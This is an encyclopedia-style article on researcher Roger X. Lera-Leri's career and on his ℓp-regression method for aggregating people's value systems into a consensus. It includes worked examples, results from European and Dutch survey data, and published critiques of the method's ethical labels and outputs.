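# Roger X. Lera-Leri: career and research on combining people's value systems

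## Education, supervisors and present role

Roger X. Lera-Leri is a researcher at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA-CSIC), part of the Spanish National Research Council, on a university campus in Bellaterra, near Barcelona. He trained as a physicist and works on optimisation, the branch of mathematics and computing concerned with finding the best solution within a set of constraints. He is first author of a method for combining many people's values into a single set that an AI system or a policymaker could follow. It appeared at a conference in 2022 and, in extended form, in a journal in 2024.

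In *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022) write that researchers who want AI systems to respect human values have mostly written as if there were only one set of values. But people disagree, so someone who builds a system for a town or a country has to decide whose values count and how much. Taking an average is one such decision, since it gives a small group with unusual views little influence. In their method, the user makes this decision by choosing a number p, called the ethical principle, which sets how strongly the people furthest from the consensus influence it.

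Value alignment is the problem of making an AI system act in accordance with human values. Lera-Leri and colleagues take their wording from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who wrote in a 2020 article in *Minds and Machines* that an aligned agent does "what it morally ought to do", as defined by either one person or a whole society. This is clear enough in principle for one person but not for a society, because, as Gabriel argues, following John Rawls, reasonable people hold conflicting beliefs about values. Gabriel uses the term "pluralistic value alignment" for value alignment in a group whose members hold different values.

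Suppose the residents of a block of flats hand control of the shared heating to an AI system. One of them cares most about carbon emissions, another about the bill, and a third has a newborn and wants the place warm. To serve all three, the system has to learn each resident's priorities and have a rule for combining them. The residents may also interpret the same value differently. Two of them may both care about fairness, but one thinks it means equal temperatures and the other thinks it means equal bills. In Lera-Leri's papers, a person's value system is their values together with how they interpret and rank them.

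### Career record

Lera-Leri finished his physics degree at the University of Barcelona in 2020, according to the biography for his institute seminar *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, which he gave under the shorter surname Lera. At the time of the seminar he was a doctoral student at IIIA-CSIC, with interests in ethics and AI, explainable AI and combinatorial optimisation. The seminar announcement is undated, but its title and most of its abstract match the 2022 paper. That paper came out in May 2022 at AAMAS, an international conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems, so the talk was probably around the same time. The biography doesn't say when he started his doctorate, but the 2022 paper uses population figures looked up in September 2021, so the research was under way by then.

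He later presented his thesis project at the institute. The IIIA-CSIC programme lists his talk, "Explainability for optimisation-based decision support systems", at 11:30 on 25 June but omits the year. The programme was online by 1 January 2026, and 25 June fell on a weekend in both 2022 and 2023, which leaves 2024 and 2025. 2025 looks likelier because nearly all the other speakers were still doctoral students at the institute in December 2025, but the institute doesn't confirm the year.

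The university where he is enrolled is also unconfirmed. None is listed in the seminar biography, in the programme or on the website of his supervisor, Rodríguez-Aguilar. The University of Barcelona is a reasonable guess, since at least two of Rodríguez-Aguilar's earlier doctoral students got their degrees there. But Rodríguez-Aguilar's own doctorate is from the Autonomous University of Barcelona, whose campus houses the institute.

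As of November 2026, it is unclear whether Lera-Leri has defended his thesis. Rodríguez-Aguilar lists him as a current doctoral student, and gives a year of completion for every former student but none for him. The list is undated. It appears alongside publications from 2025, so it can't be very old, but it may be slightly out of date, because someone listed as a master's student had apparently become a doctoral student by the end of that year. In December 2025, IIIA-CSIC's *Personal y estudiantes*, the Spanish version of its staff list, listed Lera-Leri as an engineer and no longer among the doctoral students. The Catalan version, *Personal i estudiants*, still listed him as an engineer in November 2026. He could hold an engineer's post with or without a finished doctorate.

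His most recent paper, *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, October 2026), lists him as first and corresponding author, affiliated with IIIA-CSIC.

Rodríguez-Aguilar and the institute's programme give the same title for Lera-Leri's thesis. Despite his papers on value aggregation, its listed subject is software that recommends a decision (a schedule, say, or a plan of university courses) and explains why it recommended that one, not value alignment. His work on this includes the 2026 paper and, before it, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2025), *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*.

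Both lines of work involve optimisation. They may be combined later, since the 2026 paper names aggregating value systems for policymakers as a future application of its explanation technique. It is not known whether the aggregation papers will form part of the thesis.

### Supervisors and co-authors

Juan A. Rodríguez-Aguilar and Filippo Bistaffa supervise the thesis. Rodríguez-Aguilar is a research professor at IIIA-CSIC who works on multi-agent systems, in which many independent programs or people interact, and on designing agents that act in line with human values. Bistaffa, the co-adviser, is a tenured scientist at the same institute. Judging by their joint papers, Bistaffa contributes mostly optimisation. He and Lera-Leri have published on planning research projects and, with others, on degree plans that prepare a student for a chosen job. Bistaffa has also worked with Rodríguez-Aguilar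 on reinforcement learning (training by reward) that gives agents an incentive to follow a value system.

Maite López-Sánchez and Marc Serramià are co-authors of Lera-Leri's, but Rodríguez-Aguilar doesn't name either as an adviser on this thesis. López-Sánchez is a full professor in a University of Barcelona research group associated with the institute. She and Rodríguez-Aguilar have written papers together on value alignment in participatory budgeting, where residents help decide how to spend public money, and on learning environments that lead agents to behave ethically.

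Serramià is a contract researcher at IIIA-CSIC, and his doctoral thesis is close in subject to Lera-Leri's first paper. In *Value-aligned norm selection*, Serramià Amorós (2021) asked which norms a society should enact to fit its moral values, and treated the choice as an optimisation problem. López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar supervised the thesis at the University of Barcelona. Part of it uses functions that score how actions relate to values. The 2022 aggregation paper, with Serramià as third author, describes each person's values with similar functions, so some of its groundwork was probably in place before Lera-Leri's doctorate began. Serramià is not an author of the 2024 paper.

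A second group, from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, joined the work for the 2024 paper: Enrico Liscio, Catholijn Jonker and Pradeep Murukannaiah. Liscio had worked on identifying the values that matter in a particular context, rather than very general ones like freedom or security. This filled a gap, because value systems have to be estimated from what people say or choose before they can be combined. A 2023 conference paper, *Value inference in sociotechnical systems*, with Liscio and Lera-Leri as its first two authors, addressed that estimation problem. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) then combined estimation with aggregation, and added data from a 2020 consultation on energy policy in a Dutch municipality to the European survey data of the earlier paper.

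Lera-Leri's co-authors Serramià, Francisco Salas-Molina and Athina Georgara are all former doctoral students of Rodríguez-Aguilar. Salas-Molina, of the Universitat Politècnica de València, is the remaining author of the 2024 paper, and Georgara, of the University of Southampton, co-wrote the papers on explanation. Lera-Leri joined an existing research programme on values and optimisation, so it is hard to tell from the papers alone which ideas were originally his.

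### Authorship and funding

The 2022 paper has no statement of who did what, but the 2024 paper ends with one. All eight of its authors reviewed and edited the text, and they divided the other roles as follows.

| Role in the 2024 paper | Authors credited |
| --- | --- |
| Conceptualisation | Lera-Leri, Liscio, Bistaffa |
| Methodology | Everyone except Jonker |
| Software | Lera-Leri, Liscio, Bistaffa |
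| Data curation | Lera-Leri, Liscio |
| Formal analysis | Rodríguez-Aguilar |
| Original draft | Lera-Leri, Liscio, López-Sánchez, Rodríguez-Aguilar |
| Funding acquisition | Jonker, Rodríguez-Aguilar |

Lera-Leri helped to conceive the study, worked on the method, wrote code, prepared data and drafted text. Liscio is credited with the same roles. Only Rodríguez-Aguilar is credited with formal analysis, which matters because the paper is so mathematical. Statements like this are coarse. They don't show how much of the software or the draft each person wrote, and seven of the eight authors are credited with "methodology". The statement does show that Lera-Leri was more than a nominal first author and that the method was not his alone.

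Public money, mostly from Spain and the European Union, paid for nearly all of this. In the 2022 paper, Lera-Leri and colleagues acknowledge three projects under Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme at the time: Crowd4SDG, TAILOR and COREDEM. They also acknowledge a Spanish state research grant and support from Barcelona City Council through a University of Barcelona foundation.

The 2024 paper has a longer list: ACISUD, VAE, VALAWAI, Fairtrans, Yoma OR, TAILOR again, and the Hybrid Intelligence Center, a ten-year programme that the Dutch education ministry finances. VALAWAI (Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence) is the closest to the subject. Rodríguez-Aguilar, who contributes to it, puts its budget at €3.9 million from Horizon Europe, the successor to Horizon 2020.

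ACISUD is a €183,000 Spanish project on computational intelligence for the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. It runs from 2023 to 2026, and Rodríguez-Aguilar is its principal investigator. It also supported Lera-Leri's part in the October 2026 paper on explanation, so it has funded both lines of his work.

### The public record of his views

Lera-Leri's views on AI have to be inferred from papers and talks. Almost all of the papers have several authors, so the positions in them belong to the group. For instance, eight people wrote the 2024 paper, which leaves the choice of p to the decision-maker, and any one of them might privately prefer a particular value.

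He is the sole author of only two short texts: the abstract of the seminar on aggregation, which mostly repeats the 2022 paper, and the abstract of the thesis project in the programme from IIIA-CSIC. In the thesis abstract, he writes that trustworthy AI has to be ethical, lawful and robust, and that there is a strong consensus for requiring algorithms to explain their decisions. He gives this as the reason for the thesis. This mild statement is the closest he comes to giving a personal view on AI policy.

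Lera-Leri's co-authored 2022 and 2024 papers cite the European Commission's ethics guidelines and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act as signs that trustworthy AI is a priority. In the 2026 paper, he and his colleagues connect explanation to the human oversight that international guidelines require. Such citations are common in the introductions of technical papers. They show which rules he and his colleagues consider relevant, but they are very little evidence of whether he would want those rules stricter or looser.

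There is no known interview with him, and no known statement by him on catastrophic risk from AI or on how governments should regulate AI. This gap in the public record does not show that he is indifferent to those questions or agrees with either side of them.

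## How individual value systems are described and combined

Before a computer can combine people's values, each person's values have to be expressed as numbers. Earlier AI research mostly used a ranking, such as fairness above security and security above prosperity. Lera-Leri and his co-authors argue that a ranking leaves out too much because it doesn't record how each person interprets a value.

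In one example, two mourners at a funeral both put respect first. One comes from a Western culture and thinks that wearing black promotes respect, while the other comes from an Asian culture that favours white. The same ranking describes both mourners but doesn't specify what either should wear.

### The parts of a value system

Lera-Leri and colleagues (2024) build a value system from four parts: the values that matter in a given context, the actions or policy options under discussion, the person's value interpretation, and the person's value preferences. They assume that everyone in the group shares the first two, so only the interpretations and preferences need combining. A value system can also belong to a team or a country.

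The value interpretation is a table with a row for each value and a column for each action. Each entry is from −1 to 1, positive if the person thinks the action promotes the value and negative if they think it demotes it. For the Western mourner, the entry for respect and black clothes would be positive. The value preferences can be a second table that compares values in pairs on a scale from 0 to 1. An entry of 0.5 means indifference, and 0.75 for environmental protection against economic development means a fairly clear preference for the environment.

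The original definition, in the 2022 paper, had separate numbers for doing an action and for not doing it, following the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. The distinction is useful because giving a kidney to a stranger may be praiseworthy even if declining to give one isn't blameworthy. But the European Values Study (EVS), the large survey that supplied the data, has no specific questions about not acting. Lera-Leri and colleagues assumed that not doing something always scores the exact opposite of doing it. This makes the extra numbers redundant, and the 2024 definition omits them.

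### From answers to a value system

Few people could fill in such tables for themselves. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "value inference" for working out what a group values. It divides this work into identification of the values that matter in a given context, estimation of how each person prioritises them, and aggregation of those priorities into a consensus. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) uses the same division.

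Liscio and colleagues use an imagined citizen, Amber, to show how mistakes can be traced when someone's estimated values look very different from those of her society. The list of values may have left out something she cares about, or the software may have misread her behaviour. She may also dispute the comparison with the consensus, in which case the aggregation needs another look. The researchers prefer to estimate values from what people choose and the reasons they give, warning that people asked directly about their values often give incomplete or hypothetical answers.

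The 2024 paper does this with the Dutch energy consultation, a Participatory Value Evaluation (PVE). The municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked residents to divide 100 points among six policy options and to write a motivation for each option they supported. The survey's designers read the motivations and picked out the five values people mentioned most.

Lera-Leri and colleagues took the estimation method from *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, by Siebert and colleagues. It starts with a value-option matrix, a table that has a 1 where a value is relevant to an option and a 0 where it isn't. This is cruder than the scale from −1 to 1, because 0 covers both options that harm a value and options unrelated to it. The matrix is initially the same for everyone, and the method then corrects it using each person's motivations. Where choices and motivations conflict, the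 method prioritizes the motivations, because if someone chose by weighing their values, those values should appear in the reasons they give.

In the paper's worked example, a person gives the six options 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0 points. A value's score is the total points of the options linked to it in the person's corrected matrix.

| Value | Linked options | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost-effectiveness | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 30 + 40 + 10 + 20 + 0 = 100 |
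| Nature and landscape | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 30 + 40 + 20 + 0 = 90 |
| Leadership | 1, 2, 3 | 30 + 40 + 10 = 80 |
| Cooperation | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 30 + 40 + 10 + 0 + 0 = 80 |
| Self-determination | 1, 2, 5 | 30 + 40 + 0 = 70 |

Leadership and cooperation tie. If the person mentions cooperation in a motivation and never mentions leadership, the method puts cooperation third and leadership fourth.

The corrections can matter more than the tie-break. The starting matrix also linked cooperation to option 4, which would have given it 100 points and a share of first place. But the person justified option 4 by nature and option 6 by cooperation, although the matrix linked both values to both options. Those two reasons imply opposite rankings, so the method deletes the unmentioned value from each option, and cooperation loses option 4's 20 points. (The example isn't quite realistic, since respondents only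 wrote motivations for options they had given points, and this person gave option 6 none.)

The starting matrix links cost-effectiveness to all six options, so cost-effectiveness scores 100 for every participant before any correction. The estimates therefore depend heavily on what people wrote. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that this reliance is sound. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, they found that dealing explicitly with conflicts between choices and motivations improved the estimates.

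### The distance formula

Once everyone has a value system, Lera-Leri and colleagues look for the consensus that lies closest to all of them. They measure closeness with a distance function taken from the work of Jacinto González-Pachón and Carlos Romero, including González-Pachón and Romero (2016), in *Bentham, Marx and Rawls ethical principles*. With each person's table or ranking written out as one long list of numbers, the distance is

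$$U_p = \left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_i\,\bigl|T_i[j]-T_S[j]\bigr|^{p}\right]^{1/p}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people and $m$ is the length of each list. $T_i[j]$ is the $j$th number in person $i$'s list, and $T_S[j]$ is the $j$th number in the consensus. The absolute difference between them is the residual. The weight $w_i$ is person $i$'s social influence, and $p$ is the ethical principle. Given $p$ and the weights, the consensus is the list $T_S$ that minimizes $U_p$.

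The power $p$ controls how much more large residuals count than small ones. If one residual is twice another, it counts twice as much at $p = 1$, four times as much at $p = 2$ and 1,024 times as much at $p = 10$. A high $p$ therefore pulls the consensus towards whoever is furthest from it.

Lera-Leri and colleagues use the formula twice, once for value interpretations and once for value preferences. With the same finite p for both, a single joint calculation would give the same answer, because the formula doesn't link the numbers in the list to one another. Separating the calculations lets the user choose a different p for each. In the 2022 paper, with countries weighted by population, p = 2.5 gave interpretations closer to the p = ∞ result and preferences slightly closer to the p = 1 result. Someone who wants both to be closer to the same extreme may therefore need two values of p.

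### Why this is a regression problem

The main theorem in both papers is that finding the consensus is an ℓp-regression problem. Given a matrix $A$ and a column of numbers $b$, ℓp-regression finds the $x$ that minimizes the p-norm of $Ax - b$. The p-norm of a list of numbers is the pth root of the sum of their absolute values, each raised to the power p. Ordinary least squares is the case p = 2.

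The proof goes roughly like this. Multiply each person's list by $w_i^{1/p}$ and stack the lists in one column, $b$. Let $x$ be the unknown consensus. Build $A$ by stacking one identity matrix per person, each multiplied by the same $w_i^{1/p}$, so that $Ax$ repeats the consensus once for each person. Every row of $Ax - b$ then has the form

$$w_i^{1/p}\,\bigl(T_S[j]-T_i[j]\bigr)$$

Raising the size of this to the power p turns $w_i^{1/p}$ back into $w_i$. Adding the rows and taking the pth root gives $U_p$, so any solution to the regression is also the consensus.

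Rewriting the problem as ℓp-regression is useful because good algorithms exist for it, though the step is closer to a change of notation than to a deep result. González-Pachón and Romero had relied on goal programming, a technique for getting as near as possible to several targets at once. According to Salas-Molina, Bistaffa and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2024), in *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus in Group Decision Making*, goal programming was only practical for p = 1 and p = ∞.

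The way to solve the regression depends on p:

- At p = 2 there is an exact formula, and it reduces to the weighted mean of everyone's numbers.
- At p = 1 linear programming works. Each residual gets its own variable, which has to be at least as large as the difference in either direction, and the program minimises the weighted total.
- At p = ∞ linear programming works again, with a single variable that has to be at least as large as every residual.
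- At any other p, Lera-Leri and colleagues use iteratively reweighted least squares.

That last method rewrites $|r|^p$ as $|r|^{p-2}$ times $r^2$. It treats $|r|^{p-2}$ as a temporary weight, solves the easy p = 2 problem, recalculates the weights from the new residuals and repeats until the answer converges. Simple versions can fail to converge when p is 3 or more. Lera-Leri and colleagues use a 2019 version by Deeksha Adil, Richard Peng and Sushant Sachdeva, which is proven to converge.

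### An example by hand

Each number in the consensus can be calculated separately, so an example with one number shows the whole method. Suppose three people score how far a proposed rule promotes fairness, giving it 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9.

| p | Equal weights | First person's weight tripled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.467 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.517 | 0.447 |
| 10 | 0.549 | 0.528 |
| ∞ | 0.55 | 0.55 |

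For scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the consensus at p = 1 is the median, 0.3, and it would stay the same if the third person lowered their score from 0.9 to 0.4. At p = 2 it is the mean, so everyone's exact score matters. At p = ∞ it is the midpoint between the two extremes, 0.55, and the middle person's score has no effect. At p = 3 the consensus $x$ satisfies $(x-0.2)^2+(x-0.3)^2=(0.9-x)^2$, which gives 0.517, already most of the way to 0.55.

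Tripling the first person's weight moves the mean from 0.467 to 0.36 but doesn't change the result at p = ∞. This is because the weights enter the theorem as $w_i^{1/p}$, which tends to 1 for any weight above zero as p grows. So if a user weights countries by population and then chooses a very high p, the population figures have almost no effect.

Salas-Molina and colleagues write the formula with $w_i^p$ in place of $w_i$, so the weights still affect the result when $p$ is infinite and the formula protects the people furthest from the consensus. In the example, the tripled weight would then give 0.375 instead of 0.55. Neither version is wrong, but a policymaker ought to know which one the software uses.

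Another complication at p = ∞ is that many different consensuses can tie for best. This happens because the formula depends only on the largest residual in the whole list, so it fixes the entry where people disagree most but lets the others vary within limits. Taking the midpoint of every entry, as in the example, is one way to choose among the tied consensuses, but a solver may return a different one. This is probably why the 2022 and 2024 papers give different p = ∞ results for non-religious Europeans' judgement of divorce (0.234 and 0.159), although they appear to use the same survey figures.

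Two consensuses can tie at p = ∞ even when one is much further from most of the opinions. Salas-Molina and colleagues tested their method on the views of seven recreational users of a forest in Lycksele, Sweden, who had compared five criteria for a forest plan. At p = ∞ the largest residual was 4 and the average was 3.03. When they minimised the p = 1 and p = ∞ distances together, the largest residual was still 4 but the average fell to 1.13.

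Combining several values of p is also a step towards letting each member of the group choose their own, which the 2022 paper left for future work. But the distances are on different scales. In the forest data, the p = 1 distance was about 184 and the p = ∞ distance was 4, so when Salas-Molina and colleagues added them, p = ∞ had no effect. They fixed this by dividing each distance by the smallest value it could reach on its own.

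### Are the labels right?

Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 "utilitarian" and p = ∞ "egalitarian". Both labels go back to González-Pachón and Romero, who used the mathematics before they gave it an ethical interpretation. The abstract of their *Distance-based consensus methods* (1999) mentions only minimising total or maximum disagreement. In *The design of socially optimal decisions in a consensus scenario* (2011), they referred to a majority principle and a minority principle. By 2016 they were linking p = 1 to Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, and p = ∞ to John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off.

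They had a third principle, named after Karl Marx, under which everyone must be equally far from the consensus. Lera-Leri and colleagues leave it out because it often has no solution. For instance, no number is equally far from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9.

The ethical labels fit only if being close to the consensus is the same as being well off. Salas-Molina and colleagues treat them as the same by defining welfare as the negative of the distance from the consensus. But utilitarianism is about how people's lives go. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) describes its best-known form as doing whatever creates the greatest happiness for the greatest number. In a block of flats with shared heating, a resident may agree almost perfectly with the consensus that emissions matter most and still be ill from the cold, while a neighbour who rejects that consensus may be comfortable.

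Salas-Molina and colleagues illustrate the two principles with a choice between a car park, which would suit a majority who drive, and a bike lane, which would help the worse-off cyclists. The example is persuasive because it is about who gains from the decision. However, the formula uses only people's opinions, so it can't take those gains into account, and the person with the most extreme opinion may also be the richest.

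If disagreeing with the consensus makes people worse off, whether the "utilitarian" label fits p = 1 depends on how fast the harm grows with the residual. If the harm is proportional to the residual, p = 1 minimises the total, as the label implies. If it grows with the square of the residual, the total is smallest at the mean, which is p = 2. A utilitarian who thinks large disagreements are disproportionately bad therefore shouldn't choose p = 1.

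The "egalitarian" label has a different weakness. At p = ∞ the worst-off person is whoever has the largest residual on any one entry, so someone moderately far from the consensus on everything counts as better off than someone very far from it on one point. The 2011 names, "majority" and "minority", are more accurate because they imply less, although at p = ∞ the minority may be a single person.

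## What the method finds in survey data, and the objections to it

Lera-Leri and his co-authors tried the method on data from 34 countries in the European Values Study and from 795 residents in the Súdwest-Fryslân energy consultation. In both cases, the choice of p changes the consensus. But several results at p = 1 and p = ∞ are arbitrary or empty when checked against the published tables.

### Thirty-four European countries

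The European example has two values, religiosity and permissiveness, and two actions, divorce and parenthood by homosexual couples. In the 2022 paper, Lera-Leri and colleagues present it as a simplified illustration and say it gives no realistic insight into European values. A country's preference for religiosity is the share of its people who call religion important in their lives (0.94 in Georgia, 0.22 in Czechia), and its preference for permissiveness is the remaining share. The country's interpretation of religiosity is how its religious people judge the two actions, and its interpretation of permissiveness is how its non-religious people judge them.

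This is a rough stand-in for a value system, since a person can be both religious and permissive, but it makes one result easy to interpret. At p = 2 with population weights, the consensus is roughly the share of people across all 34 countries who think religion is important, 49.5%.

| p | Preference for religiosity, equal weights | Preference for religiosity, population weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
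| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

When countries are weighted by population, permissiveness comes first at p = 1 and p = 2, and religiosity comes first from p = 3 upwards. Lera-Leri and colleagues explain that large countries such as Germany, France and Great Britain favour permissiveness and dominate the consensus at low p. As p rises, the weights matter less and Georgia pulls the consensus towards religiosity.

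The judgements of the actions also depend on p and the weights. With population weights, religious Europeans are neutral on same-sex parenthood at p = 1 (0.007) and mildly against it at p = 2 (−0.128). With equal weights, they are against it at every p in the published table.

In the 2022 paper's country figures, 17 countries fall on each side of 0.5, and the two in the middle are Lithuania at 0.48 and Russia at 0.51. With equal weights and p = 1, every number from 0.48 to 0.51 has the same total distance from the 34 countries, because moving within that range brings the number closer to 17 countries and takes it just as far from the other 17. The published 0.504 is where the solver happened to stop. It could as easily have stopped at 0.49, which would have put permissiveness first, so the result shows no real preference.

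The flip under population weights is better supported, because 0.444 and 0.580 are well apart, but the result at p = 2 is very close to a tie. Lera-Leri and colleagues treat values less than 0.05 apart as tied in the Dutch rankings, which run from 1 to 5, but they use no such margin for the European preferences. Scaled to a range of 0 to 1, the margin would be 0.0125, and both the equal-weight result at p = 1 and the population-weight result at p = 2 would count as ties.

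At p = ∞, the consensus is 0.58, the midpoint of the values for Georgia (0.94) and Czechia (0.22). Together, these two countries have about 2% of the population of the 34 countries. The values for the other 32 could be anywhere between those two figures without changing the consensus.

Setting p = ∞ determines even less about the judgements of the actions, because it fixes only the entry with the widest disagreement. That entry is non-religious people's judgement of same-sex parenthood, which ranges from −0.85 in Azerbaijan to 0.70 in Iceland, so the largest residual is 0.775. For religious people's judgement of divorce, any value from about −0.22 to 0.28 keeps every country's residual within 0.775. Lera-Leri and colleagues read their published value of 0.027 as slight acceptance, but a value showing slight disapproval would have been equally optimal.

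### The Dutch energy consultation

For the Participatory Value Evaluation (PVE), everyone had equal weight. The table gives each value's position in the consensus ranking, where 1 is the top and positions can be fractions.

| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
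| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

At p = 1, cost-effectiveness and nature tie for first place, and the other three values tie behind them. From p = 2 to p = 10, cost-effectiveness is alone in first place and nature is second. Part of cost-effectiveness's lead may come from the starting matrix, which favoured it. At p = ∞, all five values tie.

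The five values tie at p = ∞ presumably because at least one of the 795 residents put each value first and at least one put it last, which gives every value a score of 3, the midpoint of 1 and 5. The tie therefore isn't evidence that residents care equally about the five values. Such a tie is more likely in a larger survey, so at p = ∞ more answers tend to make the consensus less informative.

The value-option matrices record whether each value is relevant to each option. Their consensus has the same number in every entry at both p = 1 and p = ∞. At p = 2, each entry is the share of residents who link the value to the option. The highest share is 45.2%, for leadership and the option in which the municipality takes the lead. Because every share is below half, every entry is 0 at p = 1, so no value counts as relevant to any option. At p = ∞, every entry is 0.5, because for each pair at least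 one resident has a 1 and at least one has a 0.

The values of p in between don't add much either. If a share $f$ of people have a 1 and everyone has equal weight, setting the derivative of the distance to zero gives the consensus $x$ for any finite p above 1:

$$\frac{x}{1-x}=\left(\frac{f}{1-f}\right)^{1/(p-1)}$$

A larger $f$ always gives a larger $x$, so p changes the spacing between the entries but keeps them in the same order as the plain average. A high p moves them closer together. For example, about three of the 795 residents linked leadership to becoming a major energy supplier, and at p = 10 that pair scores 0.35, compared with 0.49 for the pair that 45.2% of residents linked.

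The starting matrix has 22 ones among its 30 entries, but the published averages imply that a typical resident's final matrix has fewer than three. Deleting links that conflict with people's motivations could hardly remove so many. Perhaps the final matrices record only the values that people mentioned. If so, a 0 often means that the resident didn't mention the value, not that they thought it irrelevant.

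### Advice on choosing p

To help a decision-maker choose p, Lera-Leri and colleagues calculate a transition point, the value of p whose consensus is equally far from the p = 1 and p = ∞ results. They call lower values of p utilitarian and higher ones egalitarian. They also find a limit point, beyond which the consensus is practically the same as at p = ∞.

| Data | Transition point | Limit point |
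| --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch value rankings | about 3 | 13 |
| Dutch value-option matrices | about 3 | 15 |
| European value preferences | between 2 and 3 | 6 |
| European value interpretations | between 2 and 3 | 7 |

The European rows use population weights. Because the transition points depend on the data, p = 5 is a moderate choice in one survey and nearly the extreme in another. Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to plot the distances for preferences and interpretations separately before choosing p. A p below both transition points is utilitarian for both, a p above both is egalitarian for both, and a p between them is utilitarian for one and egalitarian for the other.

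This is sensible, but the transition point is only as meaningful as the two results it lies between. For the Dutch matrices, those results are a table of zeros and a table of halves, and the transition point marks the halfway point between them.

The second piece of advice is to look at the residuals, the gaps between individuals and the consensus. In the Dutch rankings, moving from p = 1 to p = ∞ cuts the largest residual from 3.0 to 2.0 and raises the mean residual by up to 8%. In the matrices, the largest residual halves, from 1.0 to 0.5, but the mean rises sevenfold according to Lera-Leri and colleagues, though their published averages imply a factor of about 5.4. They leave the decision-maker to judge whether the gain for the minority is worth the loss to everyone else.

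For the rankings, the worst residual falls by a third while the average rises by only 8%, but the resulting consensus gives the municipality a five-way tie. A ranking in which everything ties is never very far from anyone's, so it does well on residuals while giving no guidance. A decision-maker should therefore look at the consensus itself as well as the residuals.

### Do the tools of social choice suit moral values?

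The distance formula comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine votes and preferences. In *Finding Our Moral Values*, Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025) argue that preference aggregation "cannot be readily applied" to value systems because it treats options as indivisible, like candidates on a ballot, whereas a value comes with judgements about actions. Their second reason is that social choice theorists emphasise formal axioms, while a method's ethical properties and intended use matter more for moral values.

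The first reason is a weak objection to Lera-Leri's method, which combines interpretations as well as preferences. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025), a longer version of the critique, credits the method for this.

The second objection has more force. Abia Alonso and colleagues concede that the method has some classic social-choice properties in special cases, but write that its creators neither studied its ethical properties nor described the uses it suits. Lera-Leri and colleagues cite earlier work for the social-choice properties, but acknowledge that its ethical interpretation covers only p = 1 and p = ∞. The intermediate values of p, which are the main technical advance, therefore have no ethical argument of their own.

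Marc Serramià co-wrote both the 2022 paper on the method and the 2025 critique, so he is partly criticising his own work. If anything, this makes the critique's complaint about missing ethical analysis more credible.

Abia Alonso and colleagues also warn that a combined interpretation of a value may be one that nobody holds. Suppose two people rank security first, but one thinks widespread gun ownership promotes it and the other thinks gun control does. The consensus will rank security first and take a middling view of guns that neither of them holds. One remedy is to split the value into "public security" and "personal security", which turns the dispute into one about priorities. Abia and colleagues also suggest leaving a value out of the consensus if interpretations of it vary too much.

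The most constructive part of the critique is the principle of minimal decision divergence, under which the consensus should lead to decisions as close as possible to those each person's own value system would lead to. A consensus can be close to people's values without achieving this, as the Dutch results show. Residents gave an average of 29.05 points to the option in which the municipality takes the lead and 4.71 to becoming a major energy supplier. But with the consensus matrix at p = 1 or p = ∞, all six options look the same on every value, so the matrix gives no reason to choose one over another.

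Even at p = 2, the consensus matrix and the consensus ranking don't agree well. Scoring the matrix with the average points, as the estimation method does for each resident, puts leadership clearly first, with 15.3 against 10.8 for cost-effectiveness. The ranking puts leadership in a three-way tie behind cost-effectiveness and nature. The sparse matrices may explain some of this, but the method calculates interpretations and preferences separately, so it can't ensure that the results agree.

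A method built on minimal decision divergence would address this directly. Abia Alonso and colleagues have proposed the principle but not yet an algorithm, and they expect that methods tailored to one use will need more money and computing power. They also point out that Lera-Leri's method needs a lot of data, because it requires each citizen's interpretation of every value. A town that can't afford the surveys could ask a citizens' panel to agree on shared values by discussion, although panels have problems too, such as groupthink.

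### One consensus or several

Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, object to having a single consensus at all, and to computing it centrally. In their method, a software agent represents each person, who has a value system and a limit on how far they will move from it. The agents are linked in a network. At each step, an agent adjusts its value system towards those of the agents it is linked to, while still giving weight to its original one. Links last only while both sides stay within their limits, so the network can break up into groups, each with its own agreement.

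Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on the same two surveys, with slightly different samples of 876 residents and 36 countries. Nobody had asked the participants how far they would compromise, so the researchers set those limits from the distances between pairs of value systems.

| Limit on compromise | Groups of residents | Average distance between members' matrices | Groups of countries | Average distance between members' matrices |
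| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower quartile | 45 | 0.29 | 11 | 0.10 |
| Median | 8 | 0.84 | 2 | 0.52 |
| Upper quartile | 3 | 1.86 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Maximum | 1 | 2.47 | not run | not run |

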